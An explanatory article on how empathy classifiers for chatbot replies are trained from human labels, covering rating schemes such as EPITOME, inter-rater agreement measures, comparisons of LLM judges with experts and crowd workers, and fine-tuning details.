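# Automated empathy scoring of chatbot replies: how classifiers are trained on human labels and what their accuracy shows

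## What an empathy score is and how one is produced

An empathy score is a number that represents how empathetic a piece of text is. In chatbot research, the text is usually a reply to someone who has described a problem, and the score often comes from an empathy classifier, a language model trained on human ratings to assign text an empathy level. Researchers use these scores to compare chatbots, to choose which of several candidate replies a user sees, and to train new models. People often rate the replies themselves when there are only a few hundred. A classifier is more practical when there are hundreds of thousands, or when replies must be rated during a conversation.

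Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) built the widely used EPITOME scheme for online forums where untrained volunteers answer people in distress, and describe it in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. It gives each reply separate ratings, from 0 (none) to 2 (strong), for emotional reactions (expressing warmth or concern), interpretations (showing an understanding of what the person feels) and explorations (asking about what the person has left out). Suppose someone writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack. "Everything will be fine" counts as a weak emotional reaction, while "I feel really sad for you" counts as a strong one because it names the feeling. "Try talking to friends" gets 0 on all three because advice alone does not count as empathy under this scheme.

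These ratings are easy to dispute. Someone in a panic might well prefer a practical suggestion to a stranger's sadness. Whether that is an objection to the score depends on which kind of empathy the score is meant to measure.

### Three senses of empathy

Psychologists often treat empathy as a trait, a lasting disposition to understand other people and feel with them. They usually measure it with self-report questionnaires, which include items such as "It upsets me to see someone being treated disrespectfully". Expressed empathy is what a rater finds in the words of a reply. Perceived empathy is the degree to which the recipient reports feeling understood or cared for.

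Counselling research has long distinguished between expressing empathy and receiving it. In *The empathy cycle*, Barrett-Lennard (1981) divided an empathic exchange into stages. A listener resonates inwardly with what a speaker expresses, then tries to convey that understanding, and the speaker takes it in or fails to. Barrett-Lennard saw room for "considerable slippage" between these stages, and expected measures taken at different stages to be moderately associated at best. Consistent with this, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) noted in *Empathy*, a review of psychotherapy research, that outsiders' ratings of session tapes correlate only moderately with clients' own reports.

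People's trait empathy can be almost unrelated to the empathy they express. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) gave 968 people trait-empathy questionnaires and then had them comfort, by text message, a chatbot playing someone with a problem such as a lost job or a relative with cancer. An LLM judge, which is a general-purpose large language model prompted to rate text without being trained for the task, scored the messages. Trait empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in those scores. The participants were also poor at assessing their own messages. 87% thought they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while the LLM judge rated 9% as having done so effectively. A strict judge may account for some of that gap, but strictness would not explain why participants' self-ratings were almost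 unrelated to the judge's ratings.

Trait empathy may matter more in face-to-face conversation. *Are You Really Empathic?* (Hasan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 pairs in which one person told the other about a personal experience. Speakers reported more empathy from listeners with high trait scores. But the pairs were drawn from only 18 people, and a listener in the same room can use facial expressions and tone of voice.

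The trait sense of empathy hardly applies to a chatbot. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) point out in *SENSE-7* that nobody can meaningfully interview a system about its trait empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) also set the trait aside and ask only how words may make someone feel.

A text classifier's only input is text, so it can observe expressed empathy but not the writer's disposition or the reader's reaction. Developers could train a classifier on recipients' own ratings to predict perceived empathy, but such ratings are hard to collect. Sharma and colleagues explain that asking people in a mental health crisis to rate the replies they receive is difficult and ethically risky. They used expressed empathy instead, citing its "strong correlation" with good results in psychotherapy. "Strong" seems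 generous, because when Elliott and colleagues pooled the studies, observers' ratings of empathy correlated with therapy outcome at 0.25. Clients' own ratings correlated at 0.32, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The word "perceived" can mislead in this literature, because many researchers use it to mean perceived by an outsider. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) reports that people perceived more empathy in replies from language models than in replies from humans, but those people were independent raters reading replies to other people's Reddit posts. In Perceived Empathy, one of the rating schemes that Kumar and colleagues compared in 2025, annotators guess how far a reply would make the other person feel understood. Under the definitions above, both studies measured expressed empathy.

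### A loosely defined target

Raters scoring expressed empathy still need to know what to look for, and researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for handling human language, have often not specified it. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) sorted 48 papers by how they described empathy. Of these, 28 had no usable definition: eight gave no description, ten left readers to infer one from the task or the system's design, and ten were vague or blurred empathy together with something else, such as sympathy.

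Their second complaint is that NLP papers tend to focus on the emotional side of empathy. Psychologists distinguish emotional empathy, which is an emotional reaction to another person, from cognitive empathy, which is working out what the other person thinks and feels. Most NLP papers took empathy to mean understanding someone's feelings and responding appropriately, but in practice this tended to mean detecting an emotion and replying in a matching tone. The most common evaluation, used in 19 of the 48 papers, was a single rating or label that covered only emotional empathy.

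An exchange that Lahnala and colleagues reprint from a counselling textbook shows what such a rating can miss. A patient has been avoiding exercise since a heart attack and admits that feeling pain is frightening. The interviewer answers, "It reminds you of your heart attack." A rater looking for warmth might score this reply low because it contains no emotion word and no sympathy, even though the interviewer has worked out the reason for the patient's fear and said it back.

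The same group later tested whether loose definitions do practical harm. In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025), Lahnala, Welch and colleagues took 18 prediction tasks from datasets used in empathy research, trained a model on one task, and measured whether this helped or hurt when the model learned another. Some of the tasks had no empathy labels, only labels for related things such as the emotion in a message. How finely the task's creators had defined empathy and how directly the labels matched that definition predicted the result better than practical features such as dataset size. Tasks whose labels named specific components of empathy helped more often and hurt less often. So two models can both be called empathy classifiers but have learned rather different things, and a reply that scores high on one may not score high on the other.

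### From a written reply to a number

The steps that produce a score are easiest to follow in a single small system. *An Empathetic AI Coach for Self-Attachment Therapy* (Alazraki, Ghachem and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that asks how the user feels and recommends suitable exercises from self-attachment therapy, a treatment of 20 exercises that people administer to themselves. The user plays both an adult self and a child self, and the adult looks after the child as a good parent would. The therapy aims to build the emotional security that some people missed in childhood.

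The developers did not want a language model composing freely for people who might be in distress, since such models can produce insensitive or offensive text. A fully scripted bot was safer, but only 20% of the people who tried an earlier scripted version had found it empathetic. Their compromise was to keep a fixed flowchart for the conversation and to stock each point in it with many alternative lines built from human writing. The software then has to pick one, and the empathy classifier exists to help with that choice. (A separate model identifies the emotion in the user's own message. The two tasks that NLP papers tend to run together are, in this system, two different models.)

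The team recruited respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, websites where people do small jobs for pay, and accepted 200 completed surveys. Respondents rewrote the chatbot's plain "base utterances" to sound empathetic towards someone feeling a particular emotion, producing 2,143 rewritings of 45 base utterances. One rewriting opens with a word of sympathy, asks whether the event was recent, and ends with "Either way your feelings are completely valid." The team threw out careless or copied answers but kept those that were just not very empathetic, which was useful because a model needs examples at different levels of empathy to learn to tell the levels apart. The respondents were not answering real people, whereas Sharma and colleagues took their replies from actual exchanges on Reddit and on TalkLife, a peer-support network.

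**Labelling.** A label is the answer that people give for an item and that the model should learn to give. The coach's developers drew 1,100 of the rewritings at random and labelled each one 0 (not empathetic), 1 or 2 (strongly empathetic). *A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique* (2023), a later paper on the same dataset, describes the middle level as "slightly" empathetic. To avoid a model that reflected only their own judgement, the developers then had two volunteers label all 1,100 again. Both had worked in healthcare and had experience of talking empathetically with patients.

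Each rewriting therefore had three labels, one from the authors and one from each volunteer, and the majority label became the official one. If all three differed, the rewriting got a 1, the middle level. This is a reasonable way to break a tie, but it means a 1 can show either that at least two raters found the rewriting slightly empathetic or that one saw no empathy, another saw a little and the third saw a lot. The model receives only the final label, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

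The crowd workers wrote the texts but did not label them. In many other projects, including EPITOME, crowd workers do the labelling. The coach's labels come from three raters, all between 30 and 49 years old. Alazraki and colleagues mention this narrow age range as a possible source of bias and recommend that future versions have a crowd re-score the rewritings.

The model that learns from these labels starts as a pretrained language model, a neural network made up of a very large set of adjustable numbers. It has already been trained on a large amount of ordinary text, using a general task such as filling in missing words. It has learned a lot about how language works from this, but not how to use the 0-to-2 scale. It learns the scale through fine-tuning, a second, much shorter round of training on labelled examples. The model outputs a label for a rewriting, and the training software compares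 it with the human label and shifts the numbers slightly to make the human label more likely next time. The coach's developers fine-tuned T5, a pretrained model from Google.

**Testing.** A model can do well on its training examples just by memorising them, so developers divide the labelled items before training begins. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set to check progress during training, for instance to decide when to stop. They keep the test set aside until the end, then use it to measure how the model does on items that played no part in building it. The coach's developers split their 1,100 rewritings 80-10-10, which gives 880 for training, 110 for validation and 110 for testing. An answer counts as correct if it matches what the raters decided, even if the raters were wrong. The fine-tuned model gave the official label for about 80% of the test items.

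The developers divided the model's output by 2 so that it runs from 0 to 1 and can be added to other scores on the same range. They also split the rewritings into sentences and recombined them, which turned 2,143 lines into 94,993. That is too many for three people to reasonably label, but the classifier can score any of them on demand. When the chatbot needs a line, its software scores a handful of candidates for empathy, fluency and novelty and shows the user the one with the best total. Sharma and colleagues ran their own model over 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife to see whether volunteers become more empathetic with practice, and found that most do not.

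When an empathy score is used to make a decision, it becomes a proxy score, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people care about. Alazraki and colleagues borrow Barrett-Lennard's stages and say they focus on the expressive one, which fits what a text classifier can observe. Yet their stated goal is to increase users' perception of empathy, which is the next stage. The classifier predicts how three raters would have judged a written line. Its training data did not include the reactions of the users the developers hope to reach, who read the line during a conversation about their own feelings.

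## How people label replies for empathy, and how far they agree

The meaning of a classifier's score depends on the question its raters answered, the scale they used and the text they read. All three vary widely between the datasets researchers use most. Raters also disagree with each other, more about some questions than others.

### What the raters have to judge

EPITOME raters read a message from someone in distress together with one reply and answer separate questions about emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations. For explorations, they decide whether the reply makes no attempt to explore the person's experiences and feelings, a generic attempt or a specific one. Sharma and colleagues recruited eight crowd workers and trained them with ten worked examples, a long phone call and feedback on practice ratings. The workers labelled 10,143 replies and highlighted the words that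 justified each rating.

For *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues paid 810 people to hold the roughly 25,000 short conversations in EmpatheticDialogues. In each conversation, one person described an emotional experience and the other responded. Each has an emotion label, such as "proud" or "lonely". In a separate test, crowd workers read a chatbot's reply and answered one question about empathy, scoring from 1 to 5 whether the reply showed an understanding of the speaker's feelings. They also scored its relevance and fluency.

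The WASSA shared tasks are competitions in which research teams predict labels from text. *Findings of WASSA 2023 Shared Task on Empathy, Emotion and Personality Detection* (Barriere, Sedoc and colleagues, 2023) describes a round that used essays by crowd workers who had just read a news article about harm to people or nature. The writers rated how warm, tender, sympathetic, softhearted, moved and compassionate they felt, each from 1 to 7, and the average became the essay's empathy score. Pairs of writers then discussed the article online, and three other crowd workers rated the empathy in each turn of the conversation from 1 to 5. The competition therefore has one empathy label based on what writers reported feeling and another based on what outsiders saw in the text, but neither covers replies to the person who was harmed.

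Kumar and colleagues used two further schemes in their 2025 study. In Perceived Empathy, raters read a written reply to someone's recorded story and answer nine questions on a 7-point scale. For six of these, raters guess how far the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The other three cover emotional support, practical support and the effort the writer made. In Lend an Ear, raters read a whole chat in which a person tries to support an LLM that is playing someone with a problem at work. They answer six questions on a 5-point scale, three of them about faults: giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself and dismissing the other person's emotions. The 2025 study used a pilot of 150 chats. Kumar and colleagues later collected 2,904 chats on the same platform for their experiment with 968 people.

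| Scheme | Questions and scale | Who rates | Text they rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPITOME | Three, 0 to 2 | One trained crowd worker | A forum reply, with the message it answers |
| EmpatheticDialogues | One on empathy, 1 to 5 | Crowd workers | A chatbot's reply in a short conversation |
| WASSA essays | Six self-ratings, 1 to 7, averaged | The writer | An essay about a news story |
| WASSA conversations | One, 1 to 5 | Three crowd workers | One turn in a chat about a news story |
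| Perceived Empathy | Nine, 1 to 7 | Two to four crowd workers | A written reply to a personal story |
| Lend an Ear pilot | Six, 1 to 5 | Two to eleven crowd workers | A whole supportive chat |

The schemes disagree about what is good, as well as using different scales, which could be converted to a common range. Advice on its own scores 0 under EPITOME. Perceived Empathy has a separate question that gives higher ratings for more practical help, while Lend an Ear treats unsolicited advice as a fault. Sharma and colleagues list "I also have anxiety attacks at times which makes me really terrified" as a strong interpretation, because describing a similar experience can communicate understanding. A Lend an Ear rater could reasonably mark the same sentence down for shifting the focus to the supporter.

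### Labelling one reply

Suppose someone writes, "I failed my driving test again and I can't face telling my dad", and gets the reply "That must have been humiliating. It'll be okay. What happened?" An EPITOME rater could label it like this:

- Emotional reactions: 1. "It'll be okay" hints at concern but doesn't name a feeling.
- Interpretations: 2. "That must have been humiliating" names a specific feeling that the writer didn't mention.
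- Explorations: 1. "What happened?" is a question you could ask anyone about anything.

Sharma and colleagues sometimes add the three levels together, which would give this reply 4 out of a possible 6.

If the last sentence were "Are you worried he'll be angry?", the explorations score would rise to 2 because the question is about a specific feeling. But the reply would be harder to label. The raters' form counts a conjecture about the person's feelings as an interpretation, and the new question contains such a conjecture, so a rater could count it under explorations, interpretations or both. "Humiliating" may also be wrong, since the writer might be scared of their father and not humiliated. The definition of a strong interpretation has no rule for a specific guess that looks wrong.

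Raters hardly used the middle level for interpretations. Of the 3,081 replies from Reddit, 1,645 got a 0, 1,321 got a 2 and only 115 got a 1. The form may partly explain this, since raters first answer yes or no on whether the reply contains an interpretation and then choose what kind it is. A model trained on these labels has very few examples of a weak interpretation to learn from.

### Measuring agreement

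The simplest measure of agreement, how often two raters give the same rating, can be misleading. If both raters give a 0 to nine replies out of ten, they will match on most replies even if they choose at random which replies get a 0. The measure also counts a 0 against a 1 as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 2.

Quadratically weighted kappa deals with both problems. It compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

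$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2 \, E_{ij}}$$

Here O<sub>ij</sub> is the share of replies that the first rater scored *i* and the second scored *j*. E<sub>ij</sub> is the share we would expect if each rater kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Because the difference is squared, a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

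For example, two raters might score ten replies from 0 to 2, each giving five 0s, three 1s and two 2s. If they match on six replies and are one level apart on the other four, the average squared difference is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. If they had assigned the same scores at random, 30% of the pairs would be a 0 and a 1, 12% a 1 and a 2, and 20% a 0 and a 2. The squared difference is 1 for the first two kinds of pair and 4 for the third, so the expected average is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.80 = 1.22. Kappa is 1 − 0.4 ÷ 1.22, or about 0.67.

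Now suppose they still match on six replies and use the same mix of scores, but in two of the four disagreements one gives a 0 and the other a 2. The average squared difference rises to 1.0 and kappa falls to 0.18. An unweighted kappa, which counts every disagreement equally, would be about 0.35 in both cases.

Weighted kappa compares only two raters at a time. Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works for any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. Researchers often use it for crowd work, where different people rate different items.

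Neither statistic has a natural cut-off for good agreement. A common convention calls a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 moderate and anything above that substantial, but Kumar and colleagues consider such labels arbitrary. They suggest measuring how well experts agree on a question and using that as the benchmark for everyone else. They argue that this is more informative than the F1 scores researchers usually report for classifiers.

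### Experts, crowds and language models on the same conversations

Kumar and colleagues took 50 conversations each from EmpatheticDialogues, the Reddit part of EPITOME, Perceived Empathy and the Lend an Ear pilot. The datasets' four rating schemes have 21 questions between them, counting relevance and fluency, so rating all 200 conversations meant 1,050 ratings per person. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, did this independently. Two are senior professors, and the third is a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Three LLMs (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) rated the same conversations, and the main results come from Gemini. Most of the crowd ratings came with the datasets.

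Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the LLM and the experts. For the crowd and the experts, the 2025 preprint gives a median of 0.33 in its results and 0.20 in its discussion. The 0.20 is probably a mistake, because the figures for the individual questions have a median of 0.33.

Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) summarises the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as showing that AI models judge empathy almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. That describes the numbers fairly, but the comparison favoured the LLM in two ways. First, the 0.58 compares one expert with another, while the 0.60 compares the LLM with the median of all three experts. A median is easier to agree with than one person's ratings because individual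 quirks partly cancel out. Second, the LLM's prompt contained several pages of guidance on empathic communication, with headings such as "Avoiding Unsolicited Advice", and three example conversations with the experts' scores, which the crowd workers had not seen. The study is therefore good evidence that an LLM given detailed guidance and scored examples can reproduce these experts' typical judgement, but weaker evidence that LLMs recognise empathy better than ordinary people do.

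Agreement depended heavily on the question:

| Question | Between experts | LLM and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical support (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Feeling understood (Perceived Empathy) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
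| Empathy (EmpatheticDialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Each kappa rests on only 50 conversations, so small differences between them don't mean much. It makes sense, though, that experts agree more when they can point to something in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, than when they have to decide whether a reply shows understanding. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern among trained crowd workers, with an average kappa of 0.76 for explorations and 0.61 for interpretations.

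The experts' overall agreement on interpretations was 0.29, but two of them agreed with each other at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. It seems more likely that one expert read the question differently than that all three were guessing. Kumar and colleagues gave the experts only a brief overview of each scheme, and they point out that communication researchers normally train raters together until they agree. Trained raters have reached an alpha of 0.73 on another scheme for judging supportive messages, so the experts would probably have agreed more with training.

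Some evidence also suggests that interpretations are not always hard to judge. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, which used similar categories for psychotherapy sessions, reports its highest agreement on interpretation (0.75) and its lowest on emotional reactions (0.60). These figures are intraclass correlations, another measure of agreement, so they are not directly comparable with kappas. Perhaps therapists state their interpretations more clearly than Reddit users do.

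Asking raters more questions doesn't necessarily provide more information. In Perceived Empathy, experts answered nine questions about replies. For each of eight questions, their ratings on the other questions together predicted at least 90% of the variation. Someone who thinks a reply would make a person feel validated nearly always thinks it would make them feel affirmed. A model trained on all nine questions would therefore learn far fewer than nine separate things.

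The LLMs did worst on dismissing emotions, where their agreement with the experts was between 0.05 and 0.17 across all three models and two prompt styles. The experts agreed with each other at 0.49. If few of the 50 chats contained a clear dismissal, one or two ratings could change the LLMs' figures a lot. The result is still a worrying exception, because replies that dismiss someone's distress are among the things developers would most want an automatic rater to catch.

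### Why crowds give higher ratings

Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues call this empathy inflation and suggest that untrained raters give people credit for meaning well. (Three of the 21 questions ask about faults, so a higher rating is not always a kinder one.)

In one example, a supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a personal problem as something that happens to everyone. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the other three saw it as validating emotions, encouraging elaboration and demonstrating understanding. In 48% of the chats that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter was validating emotions or showing understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

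Other disagreements are less clearly the crowd's fault. In an EPITOME example, a reply to a lonely person included "Being alone is difficult" and "I reconnected with an old friend". The experts rated the reply's interpretation as weak, based on the first phrase, while the crowd worker rated it as strong, based on the second. Kumar and colleagues treat the crowd worker's rating as a mistake because the second phrase doesn't directly address feelings. But EPITOME raters had learned that describing a similar experience counts as a strong interpretation, so the crowd worker may have been following the rules more closely than the experts were.

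Crowd workers did better across the EPITOME results than the headline figure suggests. Their kappa with the experts was 0.70 on emotional reactions, compared with 0.53 between experts, and 0.37 on interpretations, compared with 0.29. Here too, crowd workers benefit from being compared with the experts' median, which is steadier than one expert's ratings, and they did worse than the experts on explorations. Still, these crowd workers had the most training, so the paper's conclusion that training crowd workers doesn't close the gap seems too strong.

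Inflation also lowers kappa, though this may not matter for every use. Suppose one rater gives four replies 0, 0, 1 and 1, and another gives them 1, 1, 2 and 2. They agree completely about which replies are better, but their weighted kappa is only 0.33. Either rater would do for a developer who only needs to rank candidate replies, but not for someone who wants to know whether a chatbot reaches a certain standard, because the two raters can disagree about whether the same reply meets it. A higher rating is also not necessarily wrong, since the recipients in one of these datasets gave ratings closer to the crowd's than to the experts'.

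### Turning several ratings into one label

The self-attachment coach's developers combined their three ratings by majority vote. The other usual method is averaging, and each loses different information.

If three raters give a reply 0, 0 and 2, the majority label is 0, which discards the third rating. The average, 0.67, shows that at least one rater saw some empathy. But 0, 1 and 1 also average 0.67, so the average can't separate a strong disagreement from a mild one. On a 5-point scale, ratings of 1 and 5 average 3, or "somewhat", which neither rater chose. EPITOME has one rater per reply, so it has no ratings to combine, but there is also no way to see whether a second rater would have disagreed.

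Averaging reduces random error. If raters make independent mistakes, the average of four ratings has half the typical error of one. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the raters share. If ten people all give credit for good intentions, their average will be consistently too high. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that the crowd's averaged ratings agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

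Majority voting can also make a result look more decisive than it was. In Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2026), *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, three assessors compared two empathy scores for each of 20 essays, one from the essay's writer and one from an LLM. By majority vote, they preferred the LLM's score for 18 of the 20 essays (90%), but they were unanimous on only 8 of those (40% of all the essays). The LLM's score received 46 of the 60 individual votes (77%).

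### Replacing human labels with an LLM's

That comparison was part of an attempt to fix unreliable labels. Hasan and colleagues worked with essays from the same series as the WASSA tasks, where the label is the writer's rating of their own feelings. Some of these labels seem badly mismatched with the essays. One writer expressed deep concern for the victims and their children but reported the lowest possible empathy, 1 out of 7, while two LLMs scored the essay above 6. Another wrote a rather flat account of a mining disaster and reported a 7, while both LLMs scored it below 2. Rushed or inattentive crowd workers could easily produce labels like these.

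The team had the LLMs rate each essay on the same six feelings the writers had used, then used the ratings in two ways. In the first, they replaced a writer's label whenever it differed from the LLM's by more than a set amount. In the second, they kept the original labels and added essays that only the LLM had labelled. They then fine-tuned small language models on the new data and tested them on essays that kept the writers' own labels.

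Both methods helped. Replacement worked best with a threshold of around 4 points on the 7-point scale, which replaces only the most extreme mismatches. For the second method, a model trained on the newest essays alone had a correlation of 0.33 with the writers' ratings. Adding older essays with the writers' own labels raised this to 0.49, and adding the same essays with the LLM's labels raised it to 0.51. Most of the improvement therefore came from having more essays, and the LLM's labels were at least as useful as the human ones.

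Hasan and colleagues take the mismatches as evidence that the writers' labels are noisy, and note that the two LLMs agreed with each other much more than with the writers, with an alpha of 0.80. But that would happen even if every writer had answered honestly, because the LLMs scored the text while the writers reported their feelings, and a person can feel a great deal and write a flat essay. The three assessors, who were co-authors of the paper, also had to choose the score that best matched the empathy expressed in the essay, which is much closer to the LLMs' task than to the writers'.

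The better results on unchanged test labels are stronger evidence that some of the replaced labels were flawed. If those labels had all been accurate, replacing them should not have helped a model predict other writers' ratings. Some were probably careless answers. Others may have been honest reports of feelings that didn't show in the writing, which a text model could not have learned to predict. Replacing both kinds gives the model cleaner examples, but it also shifts the label from what the writer felt towards what a reader can see.

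## How a language model is fine-tuned to predict the labels

Before fine-tuning a classifier, developers have to decide what its input will include. The self-attachment coach's classifier receives only the line it scores, so it has to score "Was that recent or did it happen a while ago?" without any information about what "that" was. EPITOME's model receives both the reply and the message it answers, as its raters did. Xu and Jiang (2024), in *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, gave their classifiers up to seven turns: the turn to score, three before it and three after. On customer-service conversations, leaving out the later turns lowered macro-F1, an average in which every label counts equally, from 78.0 to 75.6. Later turns may help because they show how the other person took a reply, but they don't exist yet when a chatbot is choosing its next line.

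Small changes to the input can also affect accuracy. In *A deep-learning assisted empathetic guide for self-attachment therapy*, the master's thesis behind the coach, Alazraki (2021) reports that removing capital letters and punctuation cut the T5 model's test accuracy from 80% to 73%. Question marks and exclamation marks may help to show empathy, or T5 may work better on text that looks like its pretraining data.

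### From text to loss

The software splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The encoder, the main body of the model, turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the version of RoBERTa that EPITOME uses. Each layer of the encoder adjusts a token's vector according to the tokens around it, so "fine" ends up with a different vector in "everything will be fine" than in "a parking fine".

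The output head is a small addition to the pretrained model. It takes one vector that represents the whole text, often the average of all the token vectors, and calculates a raw score *z* for each label. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training then needs a measure of how wrong the prediction was. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the human label *y*:

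$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y$$

Suppose a reply has the label 2, and the model gives levels 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. It would be 0.11 if the probability of level 2 were 0.9 and 3.0 if it were 0.05, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Cross-entropy does not depend on the order of the levels. If the model in this example had given 0.3 to level 0 and 0.2 to level 1, the loss would still be 0.69, although level 0 is further from the right answer than level 1. The loss also treats every label as certain, but Alazraki writes that the coach's raters were "rarely in agreement". The developers could instead have trained the model to match the raters' votes, for example two thirds for level 2 and one third for level 1.

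The training software then shifts the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of this step, and the batch size is the number of examples the software processes together. The coach's developers used a learning rate of 0.0001 and combined two batches of 8 for each step, so each step used 16 examples. With 880 training examples, one epoch (a full pass through the training set) took 55 steps.

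### Choosing a checkpoint

Loss on the training set usually keeps falling, while loss on the validation set tends to fall and then rise as the model picks up details that don't carry over to new text. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and use the validation set to choose one. The coach's developers monitored validation loss to decide when to stop, and their model was most accurate at epoch 16.

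They also used the validation set to choose the learning rate, the batch size and two other settings. The values Alazraki lists for these settings give 256 combinations. Even a partial search would compare many models on about 110 validation lines, so the best-scoring model probably came first partly by chance.

A test set should correct for this, but the developers also used theirs to choose between models. They trained eight versions of the classifier, using T5 or RoBERTa, with or without punctuation and capitals, and with or without earlier training on EPITOME. They adopted the version with the best test result. Its accuracy of 80.18% is 89 correct answers out of 111, while the next best versions got 84. Because the published figure is the highest of eight, the same model would probably do slightly worse on new lines.

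### Weighting rare labels

A model can reach a low average loss by doing well on common labels and neglecting rare ones. Of EPITOME's 3,081 Reddit replies, 2,034 have a 0 for emotional reactions, 899 have a 1 and only 148 have a 2. One remedy is to multiply the loss for each example by a weight that depends on its label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w_y \log p_y, \qquad w_k = \frac{N}{K\,n_k}$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, *K* the number of labels and *n<sub>k</sub>* the number of examples with label *k*. For the Reddit replies, the weights would be 0.50, 1.14 and 6.94. A reply with a strong emotional reaction would then count nearly 14 times as much as a reply with none.

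The weighted model predicts the rare label more readily, so it finds more of the true cases but produces more false positives. The weights also magnify labelling errors, since a 2 given by mistake counts nearly 14 times as much as a mistaken 0.

Xu and Jiang tried two other remedies on their customer-service data. Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − *p<sub>y</sub>*)<sup>γ</sup>, which reduces the influence of examples the model already gets right. If γ is 2, an example whose correct label has probability 0.9 keeps only 1% of its loss, while one at 0.3 keeps 49%. LDAM loss trains the model to separate rare labels from the others by a wider margin. Focal loss raised macro-F1 from 77.2 to 78.0 and LDAM raised it to 77.5, while accuracy hardly changed. Both gains are smaller than the 2.4 points from including later turns.

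### Three designs

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) checked whether training chatbots to be warmer makes their replies more empathetic. For this, they trained a set of empathy classifiers on far more data than the coach or EPITOME had.

| | Coach | EPITOME | DeBERTa classifiers (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | T5 | Two RoBERTa encoders | DeBERTa-v3-large |
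| Input | One line | A reply and the message it answers | Essays, single turns and conversations |
| Output | A level from 0 to 2, as text | A level from 0 to 2 and the supporting words | One of five levels, or a continuous score |
| Training examples | 880 | About 7,600 | 45,283 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.00002, or 0.000002 for five levels |
| Batch size | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Epochs | Best at 16 | 4 | 1 to 3 |

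The coach uses T5, which has a decoder as well as an encoder. The decoder generates text, so it can output the label directly without a new output head. Training still uses cross-entropy, but over all the tokens in the model's vocabulary instead of just the three levels.

Xu and Jiang used the same approach with Flan-T5, a version of T5 that Google had trained to follow instructions. Their input included a definition of what to look for, and the possible answers for EPITOME's replies were "strong", "weak" and "no communication". On the customer-service data, leaving out the instructions lowered macro-F1 from 78.0 to 72.4. Instructions can apparently help a model even when it also learns from labelled examples.

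Training the coach's T5 model on EPITOME before the coach's own data reduced its test accuracy from 80% to 76%. The same step improved RoBERTa by one or two points. These differences amount to only a few test lines, so they are weak evidence.

To predict the EPITOME labels, Sharma and colleagues used one RoBERTa encoder for the message and another for the reply. Before fine-tuning, they trained both encoders further to fill in missing words, using 6.4 million messages and 18 million replies from TalkLife. This was meant to adapt the encoders to how people write about mental health online.

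An attention layer then connects the two texts:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{R\,S^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)S, \qquad H = R + A$$

*R* contains the vectors for the reply's tokens, *S* contains those for the message's tokens, and *d* is the number of entries in each vector, 768. The product *RS*<sup>⊤</sup> measures how closely each token in the reply matches each token in the message. Softmax turns these matches into weights that add up to 1 for each reply token, and multiplying by *S* gives each reply token a weighted average of the message's vectors. The model adds this average to the token's original vector. In the reply "This must be terrifying", for instance, the vector for "terrifying" could take in information from "anxiety attack" in the message.

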